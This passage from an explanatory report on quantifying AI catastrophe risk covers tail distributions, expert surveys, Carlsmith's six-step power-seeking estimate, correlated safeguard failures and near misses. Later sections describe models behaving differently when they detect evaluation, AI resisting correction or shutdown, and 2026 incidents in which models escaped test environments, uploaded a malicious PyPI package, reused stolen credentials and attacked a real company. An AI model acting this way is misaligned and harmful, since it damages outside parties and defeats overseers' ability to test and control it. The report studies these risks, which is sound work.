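Analysts who have no basis for choosing weights can draw an upper and a lower exceedance curve and say only that the true curve lies between them. Statisticians call such a pair a probability box. In the AI example, the two curves could be the power laws with α = 2 and α = 0.7. With the $100 trillion ceiling, the expected loss would then be between $2.6 billion and $27 billion.

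A box shows disagreement that a mixture would average away, but it can quickly become too wide to be useful. If the chance of an incident is anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and the loss from an incident is anywhere in that box, the overall expected loss is between $2,600 and $270 million. The most extreme expert on each side also determines that edge alone, so a box doesn't solve the problem of the dissenter.

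*Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (Lam and Mottet, 2015) derives bounds from a much weaker assumption than a power law. It assumes only that the probability density is convex beyond some threshold, meaning that it falls ever more slowly and has no bumps. All the common tail models meet this condition. The method takes three numbers at the threshold (the probability beyond it, the density and its slope) and finds the convex tail that gives the worst result. The quantity of interest must be bounded, such as a probability or a capped insurance payout.

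Lam and Mottet tried this on 2,156 Danish fire losses of more than 1 million kroner. They estimated the average payout on a reinsurance contract that covers the part of a loss between 50 and 200 million kroner. Only seven of the fires had caused losses above 50 million. A generalised Pareto fit gave a 95% interval with an upper end of 0.23 million kroner per fire, while the upper bound from their method was 1.99 million.

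The wider bound was more reliable in simulations. With 200 observations from a lognormal distribution, the generalised Pareto's 95% intervals for various tail probabilities contained the true value only 37% to 62% of the time, while the convex bounds held at least 94% of the time. But the bounds were looser further into the tail, and for the most extreme range tested, the average bound was about 660 times the true probability.

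In the AI example, assuming only that the tail is convex rules out little. If the density and slope at $10 billion match those of the lognormal, a convex tail can drop quickly and then stay almost flat over any distance. The worst-case chance of damage above $100 billion is then 3.3%, compared with 0.05% under the lognormal, and the worst-case chance of damage above $100 trillion is also 3.3%. If losses are capped at $100 trillion, the worst-case expected loss is $3.3 trillion. Such a bound is useful for an insurance contract with a low cap. For damage to society, it mainly shows that any much smaller figure depends on a further assumption about the tail.

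### When the calculation itself may be wrong

All of these methods take the experts' reasoning as given, but the reasoning may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

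P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 in that case. The case where the argument is sound adds about 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

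A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

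Their main example is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Physicists had calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year that the collider would produce a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

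So the risk can still be low if the argument is flawed, and the result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the hardest number to estimate. If it is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk in the example is only 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues address a related objection, that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. They reply that almost any alternative estimate will be higher than 1 in a billion. This shows that the correction raises the estimate, but not by how much. A sensible starting point for P(X | not A) is the risk the analyst would have assumed without the argument, which may be tiny if nobody can describe how the disaster could happen.

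Separate arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the problem. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Physicists used this approach for black holes in the later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would decay, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars. The protection is weaker when the arguments share an assumption, as they often do.

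The same formula applies to a tail model. Under the lognormal in the AI example, the chance of damage above $1 trillion is 1 in 2.5 million. If there is a 1% chance that the lognormal is wrong and α is 0.7, the chance of such damage rises to about 1 in 49,000. The formula also gives another way to combine the estimates from the panel of ten. Suppose the nine experts all rely on one argument that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the dissenter's 1 in 100 is the right risk if the argument is flawed. The probability is then about 1 in 90,000. The number of experts who repeat the argument doesn't affect this figure, but the argument's reliability does, and the panel can investigate that.

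## How assessments of AI catastrophe treat the tail

Most published assessments of AI risk lack an explicit tail model, but they still contain an assumption about extreme losses. It comes from the question put to experts, the curve fitted to their answers or the top category on the scale.

### Nine experts and a ransomware model

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published one of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on harm from AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated how much the expected yearly damage would change if attackers had AI systems of a given ability. That damage is a product of four factors:

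attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

Human experts judged only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Following the IDEA protocol, the nine gave a best guess and a range for each quantity in two rounds. They judged ten parameters at each of five levels of AI ability, making 50 judgements per round. Each level corresponded to the hardest task the AI could solve on a test of hacking skill.

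Murray, Barrett and colleagues explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that the experts' ranges express uncertainty about the average of each quantity, not the variation from one attack to the next. No one asked the experts how bad the worst attack could be. An average includes rare disasters, but an expert may leave them out when estimating it. If 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.1 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $100,000.

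This choice also limits what the results can show. The simulation produces a range of values for expected yearly damage, so it could support a statement such as "we are 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". It can't give the probability that damage in any one year will exceed $1 billion, which is called an exceedance probability. Expected damage of $1 billion a year could mean about $1 billion every year, or $100 billion once a century. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer an exceedance probability.

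### A curve with a hard upper limit

For probabilities, the team fitted beta distributions, which run from 0 to 1. For everything else, including damage, they used PERT distributions, a restricted kind of beta that runs from a lower limit a to an upper limit b. The mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6,

where m is the most likely value. The expert's best guess supplies m, and the analyst adjusts a and b until the curve matches the expert's range as closely as possible. Murray and colleagues chose this family because it can lean in either direction and its limits rule out impossible values. They mention lognormal curves as an option for costs, but wanted to keep a single family throughout. An upper limit makes sense for a probability. For damage, it comes from the formula and not from anything known about attacks.

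Because a and m can't be negative, b can't be more than six times the mean, and the 95th percentile can't be more than about 3.5 times the median. In the AI example, the expert's 95th percentile is ten times the median, so no PERT curve fits both answers. The table shows the most lopsided PERT curve, with a and m at zero, matched to one answer at a time.

| Curve | Median | 95th percentile | Largest possible loss | Expected loss |
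|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT, matched to the median | $1bn | $3.5bn | $7.7bn | $1.3bn |
| PERT, matched to the 95th percentile | $2.9bn | $10bn | $22bn | $3.7bn |
| Lognormal | $1bn | $10bn | none | $2.7bn |
| Power-law tail, α = 1.1 | $1bn | $10bn | none | $7.1bn |
| Power-law tail, α = 0.7 | $1bn | $10bn | $100 trillion | $27bn |

A hard limit doesn't always lower the mean. The second PERT curve has a higher mean than the lognormal because its median has to be $2.9 billion for its 95th percentile to reach $10 billion. But both PERT curves rule out losses above $22 billion. If the tail is a power law with α = 0.7, even the higher of the two PERT means is only about a seventh of the expected loss.

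These figures probably exaggerate the problem for SaferAI's own model, because its experts estimated averages, which vary less than single losses. The problem is still serious if cyber losses have an α of 0.6 to 0.7, as in the studies that Chen and Wang list, because a well-calibrated range for the average would then span several orders of magnitude.

Despite the limits, the nine experts' combined results have a long tail. The simulation picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's answers, and multiplies them. If eight experts agree and the ninth gives values ten times as high for attackers, attempts and damage, the ninth expert's total is 1,000 times as large, and the average across all nine is 112 times what the other eight expect. In SaferAI's results, the mean lies above the middle half of the distribution. The tail also grew heavier as the assumed AI ability rose,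 even after the team rescaled the distributions to make them comparable. That makes sense, because nobody had seen AI that could solve the hardest tasks. But this tail mostly reflects disagreement and doubt about what AI will make possible, and gives little information about how large a single attack could be.

The factors may also rise together. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that ten parameters form 45 pairs and that most current models assume independence. Suppose three factors each follow a lognormal curve with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of about 5. Their expected product is 4.5 if they are independent, but 90 if they always rise and fall together. SaferAI's method captures some of this dependence by tying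 the factors to AI ability and drawing all of them from the same expert. Within one expert's answers at a given level of ability, though, it treats the remaining uncertainties as unrelated.

Murray and colleagues write that damage per attack probably has a fat tail and that modelling it separately would improve the estimates. An analyst could do this within their framework by keeping the other three factors unchanged and giving damage a tail based on loss records or on experts' answers to a conditional question.

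### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of people, prompting it to answer as five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The team compared the model's answers with the human panel's on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total risk were far higher than the model's, and the difference could exceed a factor of ten. The model's tails showed no clear pattern as the assumed AI ability rose.

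The model also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, which can lower the estimated risk even when the most likely value rises. Suppose that without AI the most likely value of some factor is 1, with limits of 0 and 20. The PERT mean is (0 + 4 + 20)/6 = 4. If the language model raises the most likely value to 2 but narrows the limits to 0 and 4, the mean falls by half, to (0 + 8 + 4)/6 = 2.

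In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, the AI available in October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower ranges and partly to the model's prediction that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

One cybersecurity expert checked all the model's values for plausibility. Such a review can catch errors in central values. In a separate test that Murray and colleagues describe, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. No similar test checked whether a reviewer would notice a missing tail.

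The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but thinks they can help rank risks. Even the rankings are doubtful when ranges are very lopsided, because the language model may cut more of the tail from one scenario than from another. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the tool that estimates the risk is the same kind of system that creates it.

### A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe

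In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts directly for the probability of catastrophe. Their Delphi study ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of AI risk, with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for the following five years. Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, it was still above 10% for five and above 5% for all 24.

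The table gives the five risks that the panel rated most severe if nothing changes.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
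| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The severity scores are almost identical even though the probabilities of catastrophe differ, because the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" adds no more to the score than the step from "negligible" to "minor". Severe harm meant financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion, and catastrophic harm meant more than $100 billion. Each percentage point of probability on "catastrophic" therefore adds at least $1 billion to the expected loss, while a point on "severe" adds at most $100 million.

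The top category is also open-ended, running from $100 billion to $10 trillion and beyond. The panel judged the probability of a loss in this range, but not how that probability is distributed within it. A 21.5% chance of such a loss adds $21.5 billion to the expected loss if the loss is $100 billion, and over $2 trillion if it is $10 trillion.

Harm also counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or intangible damage on the scale of civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but the team raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. This suggests that ordinary losses can add up to a catastrophe on this scale. For example, fraud that cost slightly more than $20 billion a year would pass $100 billion in five years without any single disaster.

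Raising the threshold left a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, which contains nearly all of the tail in the AI example. Under the lognormal, 5% of serious incidents exceed $10 billion but only 0.05% exceed $100 billion. An expert who accepted this distribution but counted losses in the gap as "catastrophic" would report a probability 100 times too high.

The response format may also have raised the answers, though nobody has tested this. People tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they see, and an even spread over five levels puts 20% on the top one. If the average answer gave three-quarters weight to what respondents believed and one-quarter to an even spread, the even spread alone would put 5% on "catastrophic", about the lowest figure for any of the 24 risks.

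The published figures are arithmetic averages, so a figure of about 10% could result from a tenth of the raters saying 80% and the rest saying 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how probable catastrophic outcomes are. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Some participants had nominated themselves, and all rated severity only in areas they knew, so they may have been more worried than other experts. The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different set of similar raters, but not how far it might be from the truth.

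An analyst can test such figures against a tail model. If the losses from one risk followed the AI example, a 10% chance of at least one loss above $100 billion would require about 210 serious incidents in five years under the lognormal, but about 11 under the power law with α = 0.7. Asking the panel how many serious incidents they expected would have shown whether their answers fit either tail.

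It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 probabilities as if they were independent, which would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

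Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The results are better evidence for how probabilities compare than for the probabilities themselves. For example, the panel thought that pragmatic mitigations would lower the probability of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%, and any bias from the format probably affects both numbers. The results are poor inputs for calculating an expected loss, which depends on the absolute probabilities.

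### Scenario writers and underwriters

SaferAI and the Delphi team could assess only harms that somebody had thought to list. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on total risk. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to extend the list. One group writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have never happened, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would occur and how much it would cost. An agency adds the results to a running estimate of total risk, publishes it and commissions the next scenario.

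The idea comes from an exercise in the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta on a Tuesday morning, and insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The exercise mainly covers losses, but underwriters in the new scheme would also have to judge frequency, which is much harder for an event without precedent.

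The formal model is a compound Poisson process, a standard tool in insurance. Catastrophes of a given type arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each causes a random loss with mean ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Their method covers the first two kinds. An analyst who doesn't use scenarios is assumed to notice an imagined risk only with probability π, and so on average misses

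(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

A scenario that would cost $1 trillion and has a frequency of once in 1,000 years adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst with π = 0.2 misses $0.8 billion of that.

This result follows directly from the model's assumption that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that keeping the two groups apart would restrain alarmist stories, since underwriters could give them a very low frequency. They assume this too, but underwriters may be as easily swayed by a vivid story as other people. An easy test would be to give some underwriters the full story and others a one-line description.

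The model can extend the tail, but it handles very heavy tails badly. It requires ξ to be finite, which rules out an uncapped power law with α of 1 or less. Its formulas for the uncertainty of the estimate also use the variance of the loss, which is finite for a power law only if α is above 2.

The total also depends on how many scenarios the writers include. For example, a $10 billion loss every 20 years, a $100 billion loss every 500 years and a $1 trillion loss every 10,000 years would add up to an expected loss of $800 million a year. A fourth scenario, a $10 trillion loss every 50,000 years, would add another $200 million. The scenarios can't overlap, or the agency will count the same loss twice. A scenario set on one street corner on one morning will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, so the underwriters need to know what wider class of events it represents.

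Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophes arrive independently in their model, whereas real ones may come in clusters, and that writers may favour familiar or dramatic events. They have not yet used the method to estimate AI losses. The proposal is most useful for finding large losses that other methods would miss, and less convincing for estimating how probable they are.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

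California's SB 53 uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe than expert surveys do. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "catastrophic" risks and publish the results. It applies the term to risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

| Source | Deaths | Damage |
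|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Delphi study of 272 experts | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |
| 2022 forecasting tournament | At least 10% of the world's population | Not used |

When a threshold can be met through either deaths or financial damage, one may be easier to reach than the other. SB 53 in effect equates one death with $20 million of damage, while the Delphi study equates one death with $100,000. An incident is therefore much more likely to meet the Delphi study's threshold through damage than through deaths.

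A low threshold means the law covers more incidents, but the probability of exceeding it reveals little about the tail. In the AI example, $1 billion is the median loss, so every tail model gives a 50% chance that a serious incident will exceed it. A developer could get that probability right without showing whether the expected loss was $2.1 billion or $27 billion. Also reporting the probability of damage above $100 billion would help distinguish the tail models, because it is 20 times as high under the power law with α = 0.7 as under the lognormal.

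The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on method but does not specify how to model the tail. Developers that sign it are expected to model and estimate systemic risks, which include cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Jackson and colleagues point out that it calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. A developer could therefore use either a PERT curve with a hard limit or a power law with an infinite mean. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and over time these reports could supply some of the loss data that analysts lack.

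How good a risk model needs to be depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues argue that a lower bound may be enough for deciding which safeguards to work on first, but that enforcing a limit on risk may require an upper bound. A model that leaves out the tail could therefore be acceptable for prioritising safeguards but unsafe for enforcing a limit. Their research priorities include working out whether an estimate is a lower, central or upper one, but do not mention the shape of the tail.

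They also note that nobody can check a model against catastrophes that haven't happened. They suggest testing parts of the model instead, for example with trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. Such a trial could test the estimated chance that an attack succeeds, but would show little about how much damage the worst attacks do.

### "Very low" or a number

Developers often describe risk in words. Some of their 2026 risk reports used ratings such as "very low", and safety frameworks set limits in terms such as "meaningful uplift" for someone trying to make a biological weapon.

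There is a reasonable case for giving a written argument instead of a probability. A developer's evidence may consist of test results and arguments that nobody knows how to turn into a probability, and a figure would then suggest precision that doesn't exist. Rewording a question can also change the answer, and in one case it lowered the public's median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. People also quote numbers without the caveats. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages aren't real-world frequencies, but they also write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, which makes sense only if the 10% is roughly right. A written argument at least lets readers examine the reasoning. Murray and colleagues, who favour numbers, agree that setting out how a hazard could lead to harm is valuable even before anyone quantifies it.

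They argue for numbers because verbal predictions are hard to prove wrong. Almost any outcome fits a developer's prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cyber damage, but if the developer predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, something is wrong with the model. Numbers also allow comparison with other industries. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

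The argument about proving forecasts wrong is strongest for common losses. Nobody can check a claimed probability of 1 in 10,000 against a year or two of data, whether the developer states it as a number or calls it "very low". For the tail, a better reason to use numbers is that the words cover too wide a range. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1% a year and another 1 in a million. If a serious incident has an expected loss of $2.7 billion, those readings imply expected annual losses of $27 million and $2,700. Readers may also be unsure whether "very low" describes only the probability of harm or its probability and size together.

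As a compromise, developers can give ranges. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts both severity and likelihood into broad bands with defined limits, spanning orders of magnitude. A developer could define "very low" as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. That range allows for a lot of uncertainty but can still be used in a calculation. If the developer gave a separate likelihood band for damage above $1 billion, $100 billion and $10 trillion, readers could also see roughly how heavy it thinks the tail is.

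## Estimating the probability of loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. A developer trying to place this risk in a likelihood band has no completed cases to count, whereas analysts can roughly estimate the tails for wars and epidemics from historical records.

AI systems also change faster than evidence about them builds up. In March 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions (those its developer doesn't want) was "very low but not negligible". By November, there were newer models to judge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July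 models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

An AI model, unlike a pump, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic warned that models may behave better when they recognise an evaluation. It also reported that in simulated hacking exercises, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they treated some part of the situation as fake in their written reasoning. A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use.

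### A lump at the ceiling

When an analyst extends a smooth tail to the worst case, α determines the estimated probability of that case. In the AI example with the $100 trillion ceiling, a serious incident has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of reaching the ceiling if α is 0.7, and a 1 in 2 billion chance if α is 2.

That makes sense if the worst case is a larger version of an ordinary incident, but permanent loss of control may not be. Once AI systems can prevent people from correcting them or switching them off, the things that normally stop an incident from growing no longer work, and the loss goes all the way to the ceiling. The distribution then has a lump of probability there that is separate from the tail. If c is the chance that a serious incident ends this way, E is the expected loss from all other serious incidents and H is the ceiling,

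expected loss = (1 − c) × E + c × H.

The table uses the same $100 trillion ceiling.

| Chance of total, permanent loss (c) | Expected loss, α = 2 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the smooth tail | $2.6bn | $5.1bn | $27bn |
| 1 in 100,000 | $3.6bn | $6.1bn | $28bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | $13bn | $15bn | $37bn |
| 1 in 1,000 | $103bn | $105bn | $127bn |

In the bottom row, changing α from 2 to 0.7 raises the expected loss by only about a quarter. If α is 2, increasing c from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 raises the expected loss almost 30-fold. So unless c is very small, an expert who has thought hard about α but not about c has worked on the less important number.

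The ceiling of $100 trillion is also low for a total and permanent loss. The deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $160,000 trillion at the rate implied by SB 53 ($20 million per death), or $800 trillion at the rate implied by the Delphi study ($100,000 per death). A c of one in a million would then add $160 billion or $0.8 billion to the expected loss. Because people disagree so much about H, an assessor should report c separately as well as including it in an expected loss.

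### Losses of control that people can reverse

Tail shape matters again when people eventually regain control. Suppose the damage doubles every day that an AI system stays out of control, and people have a 50% chance of stopping it each day. Each extra day is half as likely as the one before and doubles the damage, so the damage follows a power law with an α of 1. More generally,

α = ln(1/s) / ln(g),

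where s is the chance that the episode continues for another day and g is the factor by which damage grows in a day. If people have a 75% chance of stopping the system each day, α is 2. If they have a 38% chance, α is 0.7. In this simple model, the tail depends on how fast the damage spreads compared with how fast people respond, and drills could provide evidence about both.

The lump can exist alongside this tail. Suppose that each day there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system permanently escapes control. With a 50% daily chance of stopping it, about 1 in 500 episodes then ends at the ceiling. A record of 100 episodes might give a fair estimate of α, but it would have an 82% chance of containing no permanent loss. Good data on recoverable episodes is therefore weak evidence about the lump.

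### Carlsmith's six steps

When an outcome has never happened, analysts can still estimate its probability by dividing the path to it into steps. Jackson and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward as each safeguard works or fails, while a fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The first large-scale use of both was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the final version of the Rasmussen report. Along any branch, the probabilities multiply:

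P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Reactor engineers could estimate many of these factors from the failure records of pumps and valves. They could also list most of the ways a reactor might fail, which is much harder for AI systems that work in open-ended settings.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) contains the best-known calculation of this kind for AI. It covers catastrophes in which misaligned systems seek power, gaining resources and influence to pursue goals that people did not intend.

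| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that outperforms people at tasks that confer power, makes plans and understands its situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
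| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% when the report first appeared in April 2021 and had risen above 10% by May 2022. An estimate like this can double without a major change of mind. If each of the first five probabilities rises by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, the product is 10.3%.

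A tree also shows how new information should change the overall probability. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain, and keeps the other four probabilities the same, gets 9.9%. But those four may need to change as well. If powerful AI arrives in the 2020s, people will have less time to learn how to align it than if it arrives in the 2060s, so the third probability should probably rise.

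### Objections to multiplying

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the common objection that such calculations treat the steps as independent does not apply to his. But people may not adjust their later answers enough to reflect the earlier steps. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step taken alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct probability of all three steps happening is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 82% and 89%, because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control.

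Critics also object that a long list of steps drives down the overall probability, a problem the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who never give a step a probability above 90% can't reach an overall probability above 35% with ten or more steps. The number of steps also depends partly on how one chooses to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as a somewhat different set of claims. It treats an AI system's awareness of its own situation, which Carlsmith includes in the first step, as a separate precondition.

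Defenders of multi-step estimates reply that splitting a step doesn't change the result if the conditional probabilities are right, and that a list lets readers see exactly where they disagree. Both points are fair, but the first assumes that people can estimate conditional probabilities well, which critics doubt. A useful check is to estimate the chance of staying in control in the same way. If someone lists five things that must go right for people to stay in control, and gives each an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of success is 33% and the chance of failure is 67%. If the same person's list of steps to disaster gives 5%, at least one of the lists is wrong.

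A tree also leaves out the probability of any path not drawn in it. Carlsmith notes that there are other ways for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and the 5% is not meant to cover them. Suppose the six steps have a 5.1% chance of all happening and, if they don't, there is a 2% chance of permanent loss of control by some other route. The total is then 7%. Adding the omitted paths can only raise the estimate, whereas correcting errors in the individual steps can raise or lower it.

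Given these objections, it is hard to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as a measurement. The tree is more useful for finding the steps that matter most. Carlsmith's third and fifth steps have the lowest probabilities, so they leave the most room for disagreement. Someone who assigned 80% to both and kept his other estimates would get an overall probability of about 21%.

### Three safeguards, one cause

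Dependence matters even more when analysts multiply the failure rates of safeguards. Suppose a harmful action gets through only if three safeguards fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three. That cause occurs 1 time in 1,000, and the chance that all three fail is

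0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001.

The risk is 1,000 times higher, even though each safeguard fails as often as before. The beta factor is reliability engineers' term for the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause.

| Share of failures with a common cause | All three safeguards fail | All four fail, if a fourth is added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
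| 1% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Once the shared fraction reaches 1%, a fourth safeguard with the same weakness adds almost no protection. Reducing that fraction would help much more, for example by using safeguards that work in completely different ways.

Developers can't measure the shared fraction by testing each safeguard separately. If they test all three together, they need about 3,000 trials without a joint failure to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. If they look only at cases in which the first safeguard has failed, 30 without a joint failure are enough, but at 1 failure in 100, collecting those 30 also takes about 3,000 trials. Switching the first safeguard off saves time but doesn't reproduce whatever would have made it fail.

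Assuming independence makes a set of safeguards look stronger than it is, but it makes a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) look weaker. Murray and colleagues note that confidence in a safety case's conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. Twenty claims that are each 99% likely to be true give 82% confidence if their errors are independent, but 99% if the claims are all true or all false together.

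### What near misses can add

Serious nuclear accidents are also too rare for a count to give a reliable rate, so regulators study near misses, a method called precursor analysis. For each event in which part of an accident sequence occurred, they estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose reactors run for a total of 1,000 years without a meltdown, but 20 faults each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. Those chances add up to 0.02 expected meltdowns, or 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year. If regulators knew only that there had been no meltdowns, they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 330 per reactor-year.

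Several events in 2026 look like precursors to loss of control. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The September assessment added a fourth incident. In every case the model's task was to find a hidden piece of information by attacking a fictional target. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

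In the case Anthropic judged most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task before or during its attack, but a fault in the test software kept it from stopping.

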